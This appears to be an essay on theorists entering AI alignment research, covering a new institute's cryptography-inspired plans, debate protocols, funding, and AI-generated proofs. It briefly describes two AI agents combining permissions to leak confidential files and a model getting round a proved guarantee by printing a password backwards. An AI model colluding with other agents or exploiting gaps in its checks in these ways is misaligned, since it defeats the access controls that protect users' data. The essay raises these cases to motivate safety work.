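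RSA shows what a definition can add. Its plain form, published in the late 1970s, always encrypts the same message to the same text, and anyone can encrypt a message with the public key. If an eavesdropper knows that a message is either "yes" or "no", she can encrypt both and see which one matches. She can therefore always win the guessing game that now defines secure encryption, without factoring anything. In 1982, Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a definition that rules out such attacks and built a scheme that met it by adding randomness to each message.

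RESI plans to produce definitions of safety, proofs of what is and isn't achievable, and working demonstrations. It also aims to learn whether guarantees still hold when people combine several systems. Cryptographers have good reason to worry about this. If a sender hides one digit by adding a random secret digit and keeping only the last digit of the sum, an eavesdropper learns nothing about the original digit. But if the sender hides 3 and 5 with the same secret digit, 7, the encrypted digits are 0 and 2, and their difference reveals that the second message is 2 more than the first. AI agents can fail in a similar way. If one agent can read confidential files but not send them out, and another can send email but not read the files, neither can leak the files alone, but they can do it together.

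RESI's first working groups may cover verification, modular designs, incentives, cryptographic tools and law, though it had not settled the topics or leaders when it announced these plans. It plans to host visitors regularly, including some from leading AI companies, and to value sharing work early over publishing first.

The analogy is imperfect because cryptographers choose every step of the schemes they analyse, whereas a language model's behaviour comes from training, and its developers can't fully explain it. It is also easier to define what an eavesdropper must not learn than what a helpful assistant should do. RESI's best prospects may be in the systems around a model, such as the rules for what an agent can read and send, because engineers do design those.

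RESI answers the criticism that it is too slow by saying that a field can move quickly once the right people work on the right questions, that partial results can be useful, and that foundations are hardest to build after a crisis has begun. The history of cryptography gives this answer mixed support. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, and RSA followed within about a year. But the public did not widely use public-key cryptography until web browsers included it in the mid-1990s. If AI safety ideas also take two decades to reach common use, RESI will be too late for many of the systems it worries about.

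RESI hopes to shorten this delay with AI agents that suggest ideas, attack definitions, and write and check proofs. It also expects companies to adopt designs that give more assurance without making models less useful, since safety concerns already delay some releases. Companies seem more likely to adopt a cheap addition to an existing system than a new architecture they would have to train from scratch.

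### Did something else cause the change?

The main rival explanation for these changes is the success of language models. Aaronson stayed out of alignment until GPT-3 gave researchers something to test, and all the courses above with known dates came after ChatGPT. Universities will teach the dangers of a technology that more than a billion people use, whether or not a few theorists change jobs.

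This explains the growth in interest better than it explains the choice of questions. Debate dates from 2018, when language models still wrote poorly, and theorists later built new protocols specifically to solve the problem of obfuscated arguments. Without Christiano, Irving and Barnes, theorists would surely still have studied language models, but they might have spent more time on questions such as how fast training converges.

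Money also matters. OpenAI's £5.6 million is about a fifth of the Alignment Project's funding, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are among the other backers. AI companies have also paid Aaronson, Barak, Kalai and Brown-Cohen directly. But much of the money comes from outside these companies. Coefficient Giving pays for the Carnegie Mellon centre as well as Aaronson's group and Resolution, so a single philanthropic funder is behind several of the signs that theory is changing. If it stopped funding this work, it would become clearer which theorists would keep working on these problems anyway.

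Theorists may also be looking for new problems because AI is solving the old ones. In August 2026, Aaronson wrote in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that this was "pretty clearly the last year" of research in mathematics and theoretical computer science "in the style we’ve known it". AI's progress on those problems can't explain the debate work or the Alignment Project, which came earlier, but it could explain more of what happens from 2026 on. RESI, founded in August 2026, plans to use AI in its research from the start.

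### What human theorists still add

Aaronson wrote his August post after an internal OpenAI model solved ten significant open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. The result that excited him most was a new lower bound on the number of arithmetic steps needed to compute the permanent of an n × n grid of numbers. The permanent is like the determinant but without the minus signs. The previous bound grew as n², and the new one grows as n² log log n. For a 1,000 × 1,000 grid, the extra factor is only about 3, ignoring constants.

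A commenter called Robert was unimpressed. He pointed out that a method from the 1980s already gave slightly stronger bounds for other polynomials with as many variables, and that the model had applied the same method. He thought it would have made an excellent student project. Another commenter agreed that the techniques were old but said that an AI applying them in this way would have been science fiction a year earlier. Aaronson asked why, if it was so easy, the bound had been stuck for decades. Three months later, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, which implies that no polynomial number of steps is enough.

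Also in November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. Its running time is proportional to the number of links and it uses no randomness, a combination theorists had wanted for decades. Aaronson reported, in the blog post that also covered VP ≠ VNP, that they said the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the result.

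People had stated all these problems precisely before AI solved them. One of that summer's other questions came from Aaronson, who asked in 2016 how many copies of a quantum state an experimenter needs to predict the results of many measurements. Four researchers improved the known answer using ideas that came mainly from ChatGPT.

Few questions in alignment are this well defined, so AI is less useful to alignment theorists at first, but more useful once they have written a good conjecture. For instance, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to ARC's stronger conjecture about sampling, so ARC's researchers could stop trying to prove it.

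Theorists can also use AI-written proofs about AI without trusting the system that wrote them, provided that a program such as Lean checks each step. In 2025, Irving told Lean users that they could help in two ways, by formalising safety theorems and by verifying the software that safety depends on. But Lean checks only that a proof establishes the stated theorem, so somebody still has to notice if the theorem fails to rule out something it should. For example, a model could still print a user's password backwards even if a system had correctly proved that it would never print the password.

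AI may soon help with this too, since RESI wants its agents to test definitions as well as proofs. People would still have to decide whether a definition covers what they care about, and theorists have usually learned to make that judgment by working on small problems as students. Robert's complaint about the permanent also applies to alignment, because groups like Aaronson's are recruiting PhD students just as AI takes over the small problems on which earlier theorists trained.
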